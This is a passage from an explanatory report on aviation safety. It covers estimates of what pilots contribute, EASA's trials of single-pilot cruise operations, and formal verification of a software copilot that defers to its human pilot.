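The 80% figure covers human error in civil and military aviation, but Holbrook applies it to pilot error on commercial jets. The 20% figure comes from audits in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights, and applying it worldwide assumes that the audited airlines are typical. The 20% figure is at least not out of date for the period, since Chandra and colleagues also cite a 2017 update with newer observations for it.

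NASA's researchers do not present the sum as a measurement. Barshi calls it "a thought experiment" and criticises its assumptions, arguing that the 20% is far too low because pilots intervene in some way on every flight. They slow down early, ask for a different route around a storm or load extra fuel. These actions prevent malfunctions, conflicts and emergencies, but a count of handled malfunctions leaves them out.

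This objection to the estimate is fair, but it does not lead to a better number. *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?* (Barshi, 2025) attributes all successful flights to human capabilities and all accidents to human limitations, and arrives at a ratio of 628,865 to 1, which is the number of safe flights per accident. The same calculation would give the same ratio for the wings, the autopilot or anything else aboard every flight, so it cannot separate the pilots' contribution from the rest.

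Holbrook also argues from the accident record that people have contributed to safety all along. No year since 1967 has had more than four hull losses per million flights, so accidents were already rare before many of the later improvements in equipment and training. Holbrook's conclusion seems likely, but the rate has also kept falling as equipment improved, and Holbrook accepts that separating the causes is difficult, if not impossible.

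### Failures without a checklist

The working group's other data are more informative about which failures would be hard to handle without a pilot. Besides the accidents and the cockpit observations, the group studied 734 pilots' incident reports and a set of major incidents that had not become accidents. It concluded that pilots frequently reduce risk and that the aviation system is designed to rely on this. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60% of the observed flights, and only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered in the flight computer.

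Most malfunctions have a checklist that a machine could in principle carry out, but other failures surprise everybody. In 2005, software on a Malaysia Airlines 777 near Perth let the flight computers use data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The aircraft's manuals had no specific steps for the resulting upset. In January 2008, both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power at low height on the final approach to Heathrow, which had never happened before. The crew kept the aircraft under control, and it hit the ground with its wings level.

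Neogi and colleagues write that over 45% of malfunction cases had no checklist, a figure that comes from this report. The working group usually gave such figures as shares of all the major incidents, and malfunctions were a threat in just over half of those. If the 45% is also a share of all the major incidents, the share of malfunction cases without a checklist would be closer to four in five.

Neither number measures how common such failures are in ordinary flying. The working group warns that authorities opened many of these investigations because a failure was unexpected, so such failures are overrepresented in the sample. The way investigators chose their cases may also explain part of the difference between the share of major incidents involving malfunctions (over half) and the share of accidents (15%), so this difference does not prove that pilots usually save the aircraft when equipment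 fails.

Even so, these incidents happened, and a replacement that only knew the checklists would have had no instructions to follow. People in the industry told the working group that such failures may be becoming more common, partly because the electronic systems in modern aircraft are so closely connected that manufacturers cannot easily test every combination of faults. The group also found that pilots respond less well when they do not know the systems well enough, and it was particularly concerned about failures that no checklist fully covers.

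Tests of AI systems could supply part of the missing comparison. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that carry out aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. An agent must reach every goal, and it fails if it violates a safety constraint, even if it later recovers. This standard is stricter than the one in Holbrook's table, which counts any flight that ends without an accident as a success. But because the benchmark is built on procedures, its results are most informative about failures that have an established procedure.

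### Studying flights where nothing went wrong

The disagreement over the ratio is partly about what safety means. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes two approaches, Safety-I and Safety-II. In Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, and the work is to find and remove the causes of failures. In Safety-II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right, and researchers study how people achieve this in everyday work. NASA's 2019 study treats the approaches as complementary.

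One practical reason to study successes is that they are far more common than accidents. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, at a rate of one fatal accident per 10 million operations, a safety improvement can take up to six years to show up in the accident statistics. By then airlines and regulators will have made thousands of other changes, so nobody can tell which one helped.

The researchers looked for resilient performance, which means keeping an operation going safely by adjusting to expected and unexpected disturbances. Hollnagel divides resilient performance into four abilities, and the researchers collected examples of each from pilots and tower controllers.

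| Ability | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Knowing what to expect | Preparing to go around if the aircraft ahead does not leave the runway in time |
| Monitor | Knowing what to look for | Listening to other crews on the radio; noticing stress in a voice |
| Respond | Knowing what to do | Changing speed to make room for another aircraft; waiting when acting without more information could make things worse |
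| Learn | Knowing what has happened and drawing the right lessons | Judging from past flights whether a plan will work; teaching a colleague |

The researchers interviewed 21 pilots from a major airline during their breaks at a US airport and asked each to describe an unexpected event on a routine flight. Some of the actions the pilots described did not help their own flight. For instance, a crew that had hit a bird would report it on the shared frequency, which took effort but let controllers and the crews of following aircraft act on it.

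The researchers asked 12 experienced controllers, but not the pilots, how often such things happened. Ten said they showed resilient performance at least once per session (one of the several periods they work a position during a shift). Nine said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure explicitly specified, and seven of those nine said they did so at least once a day. The sample was small, and the controllers were assessing themselves just after a presentation on resilience, so their answers are better evidence that controllers recognise the idea in their own work than of how often it occurs.

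The interviews also help explain why the data are missing. All 12 controllers had filed safety reports, but none had used them to describe what they did well. They felt that adapting to routine disturbances was "what they get paid to do". The forms do not encourage such descriptions either. The event codes in NASA's own reporting system included 14 types of anomaly but only four actions that a controller might have taken in response. When the researchers asked for more, the controllers came up with 16, such as checking a pilot's intentions and cancelling a takeoff clearance.

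### Traces in the flight data

Interviews depend on memory, so Holbrook and colleagues also looked for resilient behaviour in data from aircraft flight recorders. Airlines analyze these recordings mostly to find flights that exceeded a limit, such as the maximum speed at 1,000 feet on the approach to landing. The researchers looked instead for flights that had been on course to exceed this limit but did not.

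The researchers took 500 flights that had been too fast at 1,000 feet and 500 that had not, and trained a neural network to tell them apart using 60 of the recorded variables. At each moment of a flight, the network scored how closely the situation resembled the lead-up to excessive speed. If the score rose and then fell on a flight that was not too fast at 1,000 feet, this suggested that the crew had acted to correct the situation.

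The study shows two such flights. In one, the selected speed was higher than usual for that point in the approach. When the selected speed was lowered, the nose rose slightly, the aircraft slowed and the score dropped sharply. In the other, the aircraft was descending unusually fast and gaining speed until the pilot slowed the descent. It remained faster than most flights but did not trigger the airline's flag. Losing height quickly can be a sensible way to handle excess energy, because the pilot can then use speed brakes, flaps and landing gear to slow down.

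This comes closer to observing a prevented event than the 157,000-to-1 estimate does, because it identifies when the risk seems to fall. But the event is exceeding a speed limit, not crashing, and the researchers do not consider the preceding states unsafe in themselves. Half of the flights in the sample had been too fast, presumably a far larger share than in normal traffic, so a high score is not the real probability that a flight would have exceeded the limit. Two examples also do not show how often pilots make such corrections.

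A second analysis covered 980 departures from Barcelona. Before takeoff, pilots must check the rudder, ailerons and elevators by moving them through their full range, but they can choose when. Nearly half (478) did it at the same right-angled turn onto the taxiway beside the runway, and two-thirds did it at one of five such turns. None did it before starting to taxi. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that pilots do the check when they have little else to do and can tell that takeoff is near. That is plausible, but local custom could produce the same pattern, and the researchers say they cannot tell from recorder data what pilots intended.

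The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with arrival routes. The study cites an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% fully kept to the published path and altitudes. From a Safety-I perspective, this might look like widespread non-compliance, but it might equally reflect sensible adjustments to weather and traffic. Track data alone cannot show which explanation is right.

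The study found that existing reporting systems record what reduces safety and rarely what adds to it. It also found that recorder data can show what a crew did and when, but researchers need to ask the crew to learn why. Combining recorder data with crews' accounts is difficult because the FAA's data-sharing system removes the airline and the time of flight to protect those involved, and researchers would need these details to match one record with another.

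The study also found that existing classifications of good performance tend to treat whatever came before a good outcome as good behaviour. Some list a rejected takeoff as a positive action, for example, though it can be more dangerous than continuing. Crews can take risks and land safely, or do everything right and still have an accident. Counting successes therefore requires a standard for good decisions that does not depend on how the flight ended, which the study did not produce.

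### Work since then

Holbrook and Null (2023) argue in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* that the missing data can affect design. Designers who know only how people fail may build systems that shut people out, or that replace them without reproducing what they did well. Barshi adds that a "safety pilot" whose only job is to step in during a rare failure is being set up to fail. Bainbridge made a similar argument in 1983.

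Researchers at Embry-Riddle and NASA are trying to collect better data. In a project Butler describes, airline crews fly simulator sessions with heavy traffic, diversions, shifting winds and wake turbulence, then talk through recordings of their flights. The team transcribes the sessions with speech recognition and uses language-processing software to look for signs that the crew anticipated problems, planned for them and coordinated a response. It is also developing a language model to search NTSB accident reports for resilient actions. American Airlines and Southwest Airlines have programmes for recording what crews do well, and the directors say they have seen results.

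Butler's article gives no success rates or other measurements from any of this work. Its only figures for the pilots' contribution are the 20%, the 49 million and the 157,000 to 1.

Simulators avoid one problem with accident records, because researchers can choose the disturbance and watch every crew deal with it. Holbrook notes that studies of human error have often treated good pilots as a nuisance, because experimenters had to devise far-fetched scenarios to get them to make mistakes. A study of resilience can use ordinary disturbances instead. To estimate *q*, though, researchers would also have to run the same scenarios without the crew's actions, or with the proposed automation in the crew's place, and compare how the flights end.

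## Europe's test of airliners with one pilot at the controls

European researchers have tried a limited version of that comparison to study a proposal that would let one pilot fly an airliner alone during cruise, for up to about 150 minutes at a time, while the other sleeps. Both pilots would be at the controls for takeoff and landing, and extra automation would make up for the missing pilot. Travel Tomorrow reported that Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for approval between 2019 and 2022. EASA calls the idea extended minimum-crew operations, or eMCO. The aim is to reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights, which often carry extra crew so that pilots can take turns resting.

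European rules currently require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet, and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. But they allow one pilot to fly alone while the other uses the toilet or takes a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The proposal would make this time alone routine and about three times as long.

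*Report on Baseline Risk Framework for eMCOs* (Roelen, 2023) lists the conditions for flying with one pilot at the controls. The aircraft would have to be certified for it and have features that reduce workload, help with failures and detect an incapacitated pilot. The autopilot would have to be on, with no serious faults. Airlines would probably not be allowed to fly solo segments over high mountains. The lone pilot could end the solo segment at any time by waking the other.

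### Equivalence as the test

EASA required flights with one pilot at the controls to have "at least an equivalent level of safety" to that of today's two-pilot crews. Unlike the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures, this test has no numerical limit, and the standard is whatever level of safety two pilots achieve now. A regulator can therefore apply it without estimating how reliable pilots are, but somebody has to find out what the second pilot contributes, including things not described in any manual.

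Some small jets already fly with one pilot, but that doesn't show that airliners could safely do the same. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft than for large ones, as Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) point out in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*.

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the study for EASA. Roelen began with a baseline of more than two dozen cruise scenarios, such as an engine failure, a sick passenger or a thunderstorm ahead. Each scenario starts with an event the crew must act on, then branches wherever a step can succeed or fail. For each step, Roelen wrote down what two pilots do today, what the lone pilot and the resting pilot would do instead, and how the aircraft would have to support them.

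At the planned end of a solo segment, the resting pilot should wait until the grogginess has passed before returning to duty. The two pilots should also review the state of the flight and agree who does what. The pilots may do or skip each of these three steps, so there are eight possible outcomes. In the worst one, a groggy pilot returns to duty without a briefing or an agreed division of tasks.

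Roelen planned to give every branch a probability and calculate how likely each outcome was. FlightGlobal reported at the start that the project would provide a "qualitative and quantitative" assessment. But *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compares the scenarios in words and doesn't calculate the outcomes' probabilities.

### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

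The larger of the project's two experiments took place in Munich in September 2024. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes nine test days in an Airbus A350 simulator, with a different crew each day. The captain was always the resting pilot, and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone. The captains did not sleep. A researcher took them to a briefing room or the coffee bar and brought them back when the flying pilot called. For 15 minutes after the call, they could watch and be briefed but could not touch anything or join in decisions. This rule simulated sleep inertia, the period of impaired thinking after waking.

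Each crew flew two scenarios. In one, a passenger fell ill near Lisbon on the way to Buenos Aires. In successive calls, the cabin crew reported that he was dizzy, then unconscious, then stable, and finally in need of a hospital as soon as possible. Meanwhile, strong crosswinds closed Lisbon airport. Four of the flying pilots woke the captain after the first or second call, and five waited for the last.

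In the other scenario, one hydraulic system overheated over the Atlantic between Scotland and Iceland. The checklist required the flying pilot to end the solo segment after such a warning, and all nine pilots did. As soon as the captain was back in his seat, another hydraulic system failed, leaving the aircraft dependent on its electrical backup. The flying pilot had to work through both failures alone.

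Afterwards the pilots rated their mental workload and their awareness of the situation. The table gives the average ratings, most of them medians.

| | Illness, captain off duty | Illness, captain on duty | Hydraulics, captain off duty | Hydraulics, captain on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying pilot's mental demand (out of 10) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Flying pilot's awareness (out of 70) | 39.0 | 44.7 | 32.8 | 37.4 |
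| Captain's awareness (out of 70) | 49.6 | 48.3 | 46.9 | 38.6 |

Workload was manageable for most pilots in the medical case but high in the hydraulic one. Ratings varied widely, with two pilots rating the mental demand of the hydraulic failures at 10 and two rating it at 0. The average ratings may be too low because the captains broke the 15-minute rule in 11 of the 18 runs, often to help with calculations. Many pilots found the rule artificial, especially for a captain who is responsible for the flight.

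The captains rated their awareness higher than the flying pilots did, although they had missed the start of the problem. Several said the A350's status displays made it easy to catch up. But the score goes down when a situation is demanding, so a captain told to sit and watch may score well simply because he has less to do. People also can't report what they failed to notice.

### The wrong airport

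One first officer decided to divert to Lisbon without noticing that the airport there had closed. The crew changed the destination to Faro only after the captain returned and they went through the decision together. The mistake would have added a few minutes of flying, or more if they had discovered it on the approach.

In the final report, Rutten and colleagues use this case to show how vulnerable a lone pilot's decisions are. In the detailed account, though, the first officer spotted the error himself while explaining his reasoning to the captain. Having to explain the decision helped him. In another crew, a captain who was already back in the cockpit overlooked the same closure and initially chose Lisbon too. A second pilot makes such errors easier to catch but doesn't prevent them.

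In their summary of the A350 trials, Rutten and colleagues count eight runs in which the flying pilot began a diversion before the captain was officially back on duty. The crew later changed the airport in four of them. (Their accounts of the individual scenarios give six and two, perhaps because those include only decisions made before the captain reached his seat.) Waiting for the captain also had a drawback. One first officer kept flying towards Iceland so that the captain could take part in the decision, which took them further from the airports in Britain while the aircraft's display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible.

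Crews made other mistakes. A pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed only because this set off another alarm. Three crews calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, which was still working. That made every nearby runway look too short and left London, about an hour further away, as the only option. The researchers could not establish whether the crews had done this on purpose. Both pilots were back at work by the time the crews made their final choice, so this would not be a clear example of the problems caused by a missing pilot.

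The simulator could not reproduce the social pressure on a first officer deciding whether to wake the captain for what may be nothing. Pilots also worried that airlines might one day use solo segments to extend working hours. Ending a segment early could then leave the crew legally unable to reach the destination. This would give the lone pilot a strong reason to delay calling for help, even though, in the medical case, pilots who called early tended to have less work to do alone.

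### Four minutes after waking up

In a separate experiment, in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig, pilots actually slept. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, had planned for ten crews to come twice each, but after ten months of recruiting they had five crews, who came once. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep. At 6:30 the first officer put on a sleep mask in the cockpit seat, and the captain flew alone.

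Two crews completed the full 150-minute segment, and their first officers slept for 99 minutes on average. For the other three crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later, by which time the first officers had been awake for about four minutes. The two crews that completed the segment had the same fire about 40 minutes after the segment ended.

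| Average time from the start of the fire | Awake for about an hour | Just woken |
|---|---|---|
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
| Warning cleared | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

The urgent steps took about the same time. The difference in the last row comes largely from one crew that needed 11 minutes for a step the researchers don't consider urgent. The similar times are mildly reassuring, but sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more than speed, and it may have been milder here because the first officers whose sleep the researchers could measure had woken from light sleep. One of the three just-woken first officers did not consider himself fit to act, and his captain did both jobs successfully, with more effort.

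Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. One captain suggested that in an emergency the pilot who had been awake might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up. The pilots were short of sleep and were not allowed coffee or snacks, which made fatigue more likely. Because no crew flew the same route with two pilots awake throughout, the experiment cannot separate the effect of being alone from the effect of a long, early morning.

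### What the second pilot supplies

The function that comes up most often in the scenario comparison is cross-checking, in which one pilot checks the actions and decisions of the other. Rutten and colleagues found that software could do this for some predictable tasks but not for all tasks and decisions. The lone pilot would have to check their own work, and somebody who has misread a notice once may well misread it again. The trials showed that cross-checking includes more than confirming that a pilot has pressed the right button. It also gives the pilot someone to explain a plan to, which is harder to specify as a requirement for a machine. (A later section looks at software designed to do some of the second pilot's work.)

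Noticing that a colleague is incapacitated is easier to measure. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, with an average of 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues therefore want any replacement to perform about as well.

None of the devices they reviewed could do so across the whole range of problems. A colleague notices closed eyes, sweating, a change of skin colour or an odd remark, and can ask a question. Eye trackers may work poorly with sunglasses and changing light, and the researchers expect pilots to reject electrodes. Software that checks for strange control inputs has little data to work with in cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but if a pilot became incapacitated at a random moment, the next visit would be seven and a half minutes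 away on average, five times the 90 seconds. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew at all.

Today, a second pilot who notices a problem can also take over at once. During a solo segment, someone or something has to wake the other pilot, whose thinking may then be impaired for up to 35 minutes, and the autopilot has to keep the aircraft safe in the meantime.

Rutten and colleagues cite US data from 1980 to 1989 on how well pilots do this job. A pilot became incapacitated on 51 scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Among charter and similar flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. The charter cases come from accident records, however, which could leave out pilots who fell ill and still landed safely. By the method used earlier for missed rescues, 51 successes in a row support a miss rate below about 6%. The data are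 good evidence that a second pilot helps, but they are far from showing a miss rate as low as one in 10,000.

If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The researchers don't know whether a sleeping pilot could wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. Healthy pilots also go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, but they would have to stay strapped in for two and a half hours.

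Flying the whole trip with one pilot would be harder still. If the pilot became incapacitated near the ground, a system would have to detect it almost instantly and then land the aircraft. The aircraft would therefore need to fly itself, leaving the pilot mostly to monitor it and make decisions nobody had foreseen, which is very close to the job Bainbridge warned about in 1983. A pilot on the ground could help, but would face the same boredom and sudden increases in workload, and would depend on a secure radio link.

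### What EASA concluded

In June 2025 EASA announced that an equivalent level of safety between eMCO and two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The finding holds "within the limits of the research" and takes the current cockpit design as its reference. EASA named five areas of concern: fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checks, physiological needs, and monitoring for incapacitation.

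The study did not show that the concept is unsafe. To show that, the researchers would have needed evidence that crews did worse than they would have with two pilots on duty throughout, and neither experiment included crews working that way. The equivalence test puts the burden of proof on those who want the change, so missing evidence counts against them. The researchers did say, however, that current technology would probably detect incapacitation later than a second pilot does.

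The experiments were too small to demonstrate equivalence. Even if all nine A350 crews had handled the hydraulic failures perfectly, the true rate at which crews mishandle them could still have been as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. The researchers had said from the outset that the A350 trials were meant to find potential problems, not to estimate how often they occur. The A350 also makes a lone pilot's job easier. Participants said that the same failures would have been much harder to handle in older or less automated Airbus models.

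A bigger limitation is that nobody tested the complete proposal. The manufacturers want to fly this way only in aircraft with special equipment, but the trials used simulators of present-day cockpits. Airbus had told the industry in 2022 that its design would manage incapacitation and drowsiness, reduce workload, improve help with failures and allow a safe toilet break. The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of how they would achieve this. Their designs may be better than anything in the trials, but the researchers could not judge whether they would work.

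### The dispute since then

Airbus has said that new technology would let pilots "better organise their presence in the cockpit during the cruise phase", according to Travel Tomorrow. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), a pilots' organisation, opposes flying with fewer than two pilots in any phase of a commercial flight. It argues that automation should enhance people's abilities, not replace them.

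The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, welcomed the study as confirmation of its safety concerns. It also called the result "not a final verdict", in a statement published in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. Unions have jobs at stake as well as safety, but some doctors share their concern. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, describe the two-pilot flight deck as a main factor in reducing risk. Simons was one of the study's subcontractors, so their view is not entirely independent of it.

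In January 2025, before the study's results came out, EASA moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. After the study, it stopped treating solo cruise flight as a separate rulemaking project and made it part of work on a "smart cockpit", according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. Dubois called this a change of heart in *Daily Memo*, an Aviation Week article, but EASA said the outcome was what it had expected, because it had already made clear that cockpits would have to change. In May 2026 it also revised its non-mandatory 2016 bulletin on minimum cockpit occupancy.

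The smart cockpit would monitor the crew's performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and reduce workload. EASA wants manufacturers to introduce these systems in aircraft that still have two pilots. It will consider new ways of operating only if data from normal flights show a safety benefit.

Using the monitoring system on flights with two pilots could supply some of the evidence that the study lacked, because the system and a human colleague would be watching the same pilot. In a survey for the project, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. Still, at that rate, a million flight hours would produce about 2,000 cases, enough to compare the system's alarms with what the other pilot noticed, if privacy law allowed airlines to collect the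 data. The comparison would provide much less evidence about how alert a pilot is after two hours alone, or how well a pilot thinks four minutes after waking, because both pilots would be awake and at the controls on most of those flights.

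## A software copilot verified together with its human pilot

Before software takes over part of a second pilot's job, somebody has to describe that part precisely enough to check it. Between February 2021 and March 2023, the avionics company Collins Aerospace, the Florida Institute of Technology and the software firm Soar Technology tried to do this for an air taxi with one pilot. NASA funded the project, called AHMIIAS (Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems). The pilot has the final say, while the software copilot monitors the position sensors, helps prepare for takeoff and landing, and suggests another destination if something blocks the landing pad.

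The aircraft was a simulated AW609, which takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to cruise like an aeroplane. Neogi and colleagues report that the project assumed a pilot with an airline transport licence and a rating for this type of flying, so the human still has a traditional safety role. The project modelled the pilot as well as the software, which most software verification does not do. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*.

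### Requirements from airline crews

The researchers began with Crew Resource Management, the teamwork training that airlines give their pilots. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, traces this training to accidents in which crews communicated badly, including the 1977 Tenerife disaster. The project adopted two habits from this training. A crew member who passes on information waits for the other to acknowledge it, and the pilot in command listens to everyone but makes the decision.

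These habits lead to specific requirements. If the copilot detects an unreliable sensor, it must tell the pilot and wait for an answer, so the display needs a warning that the pilot can accept or reject. The researchers then used the same exchange in the simulation, the formal model and the software.

They wrote two scenarios. In one, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal and the copilot detects the problem first. In the other, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and calls off the landing. The copilot then reminds the pilot about the GPS, works out routes to other landing sites and presents the best one, explaining why. The pilot can accept it or ask for alternatives.

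The software copilot does only part of what a human colleague does. In the European trials, one first officer found his own mistake while explaining his decision to the captain. The software copilot explains its suggestions to the pilot, but the pilot only has to agree or disagree, without explaining why.

### Two contracts and a proof

The next step was to model the team in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard language for describing a system as components and the connections between them. The components were the pilot, the copilot, three position sensors and a weight-on-wheels sensor, which shows when it is too late to abort a landing.

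Each component has a contract that states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. A tool called AGREE checks whether the contracts together imply a property of the whole team. It can ignore how each component works inside, which makes large systems manageable. AGREE relies on a model checker, a program that either finds a sequence of events that violates the property, known as a counterexample, or proves that there isn't one.

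In the sensor scenario, the aircraft has GPS, a lidar that measures distances with laser light, and an inertial unit that tracks the aircraft's movements. The copilot treats a sensor as reliable if the position it reports is close enough to that of at least one other sensor. Because agreement is mutual, there can never be exactly one reliable sensor, which the researchers also proved. But since the copilot checks only for agreement, if two sensors had the same error, it would accept both and flag the correct one.

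The aircraft navigates by one active sensor at a time. In simplified form, the contracts are as follows.

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Sensor positions and the pilot's answers arrive at each step | Reports which sensors are unreliable. If the active sensor is unreliable and another is reliable, recommends a reliable one. Switches to it if the pilot agrees, and otherwise keeps the active sensor |
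| Pilot | The copilot's reports arrive at each step | Answers "agree" or "disagree" one step after the copilot reports that the active sensor is unreliable |

The team should not keep using an unreliable sensor without good reason. The researchers expressed this as a property: if the active sensor is unreliable, then the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available to switch to one step earlier.

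The proof is short enough to follow by hand. Suppose GPS is active and unreliable now, and one step ago GPS was already unreliable but the lidar was reliable.

1. The copilot cannot have just switched to GPS, because it recommends only reliable sensors. GPS was therefore already active one step ago.
2. At that step, the copilot reported GPS as unreliable and recommended a reliable sensor.
3. Under the pilot's contract, the pilot answers now.
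4. If the answer were "agree", the copilot would have switched and GPS would no longer be active. The answer must have been "disagree", which the property allows.

The pilot's contract requires only that the pilot answer, not that the answer be correct. If the pilot wrongly rejects a warning, the aircraft keeps using a faulty sensor and the property still holds. Another of the nine properties the researchers list even requires the copilot to keep the sensor in that case. They prove that the pilot's decision prevails, but the accuracy of the aircraft's position estimate still depends on the pilot's judgement. The proof also covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. The next section deals with hazards that no requirement mentions.

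### Checking the copilot's half

The team property follows only if the copilot and the pilot both satisfy their contracts. The researchers could examine the copilot's software, which they had written in Soar, a system for building agents out of if–then rules. One rule proposes the takeoff operation if the aircraft is in its takeoff phase and in vertical flight with the throttle below 0.9.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues built a translator that turns such rules into a state machine, which is a list of the states the software can be in and the conditions for moving between them. They gave the state machine to another model checker, nuXmv, with 24 queries about the sensor scenario and 26 about the aborted landing. They used some queries to check whether a limit always holds, such as a throttle setting of no more than 1.0, and others to check whether one event always leads to another, such as a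 large GPS error leading to a report that the sensor is unreliable.

The formal checks and simulations uncovered nine errors: five in the copilot's design, two in the translation, one in the copilot's requirements and one in the pilot's. One rule covered throttle values below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, so the throttle setting could exceed its maximum. The copilot also had no rule for the pilot's answer of "agree" or "disagree", because another program was handling it. These are ordinary programming mistakes, but a test flight might never produce the exact combination of conditions that exposes them.

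More worryingly, the translator gave a variable the wrong type, so properties that should have failed passed. The researchers noticed because some proofs finished immediately. A successful proof is therefore reliable only if the translation is correct, and an assessor would need evidence for the translator as well as for the copilot.

The copilot software also did not fully match the contracts. The researchers had developed the two in parallel, and the software had no concept of a recommended sensor. They could not check the contract as written, so they proved the nearest equivalent, that the copilot does not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees. When they compared the two versions, they found that the copilot did not check whether the replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it. Steps 1 and 2 of the proof above depend on that check. They propose building the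 software from the contracts and updating the two together.

The verification also needed a description of the aircraft, which the researchers took from the flight simulator. Without it, nuXmv produced counterexamples in which the aircraft stayed at zero altitude despite full throttle, or a sensor failed and recovered before the copilot had diagnosed the problem. Excluding the first case makes sense, but the second seems quite realistic, since a GPS signal can come and go between tall buildings.

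### When the pilot does not answer

The researchers had no software to inspect for the pilot's part of the system. They wrote "requirements" for the pilot but acknowledged that nobody can really impose requirements on a person. They suggested testing the expected behaviour with pilots in a simulator and using the display to enforce some of it, for example by greying out the abort button except during landing. The display can prevent a wrong command, but it cannot make a busy pilot answer a warning.

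The 2021 proof assumed that the pilot would respond to an alert. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) removed this assumption in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*. They used AMASE, a tool that adds faults to a model of this kind, to include the fault of a pilot not responding.

Two properties failed. One, that the pilot responds, was bound to fail. The other restricts the use of an unreliable sensor, and its counterexample has only two steps. In the first step, the active sensor is unreliable, a reliable one is available, and the pilot has not answered. In the second step, the pilot still has not answered, so the copilot keeps the unreliable sensor. The contracts do not limit how long this can last.

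This is more informative than an assumption buried in a hazard assessment, because it shows which protection the team loses if the pilot does not respond. A similar analysis of the 737 MAX would have forced somebody to ask what the aircraft does if the pilot does not respond as expected. But the method does not estimate how often pilots fail to respond.

Ganeriwala and colleagues also gave the copilot a fallback. If the pilot does not answer within five seconds and the error is large enough to be in what they call the safety range, the copilot switches to a reliable sensor by itself. Unlike Boeing's four seconds, this limit does not depend on the pilot reacting quickly.

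The fallback may not fix the whole problem. The errors in the counterexample were in two intermediate ranges, below the safety range, and the automatic switch as described would not operate there. The researchers tested the switch in a flight simulator but do not describe a new proof that includes it. The switch also changes the original division of authority, because a pilot who is still thinking after five seconds has in effect agreed.

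### Learning when to alert the pilot

A copilot that reports every small disagreement between sensors would soon annoy the pilot, and pilots differ in how many alerts they want. The AHMIIAS team therefore added a function that learns a pilot's preferences. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its later choices according to the rewards it receives. Here the software receives a reward when the pilot accepts an alert and a penalty when the pilot rejects one.

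Davis, who led the project, reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the team proved each of the copilot's requirements again with the learning function in place. This was possible because the design restricts what the software can learn. In the later version that Ganeriwala and colleagues describe, the copilot never alerts the pilot to an error in the normal range and always alerts the pilot to one in the safety range. Learning affects only the two ranges in between. The team model includes the alerts and the pilot's answers but not the learning algorithm.

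So the proofs hold whatever the copilot learns, but they do not show that it learns the right thing. The worst result of bad learning should be a missing or unnecessary alert about a moderate error. How much that matters depends on where engineers set the limits of the ranges, and those limits need their own safety argument.

For the main learning experiment, the researchers replaced the pilot with a script that gave fixed responses. They ran 50 trials and tracked the value the software attached to each of its two options. After about 35 trials, the value settled at around 1.70 for giving an alert and around −1.60 for not giving one. But Neogi and colleagues describe ending training as "more an art than a science". They report that the outcome is sensitive to the starting values, and that a different method of deciding when to stop may produce a copilot with different alert thresholds.

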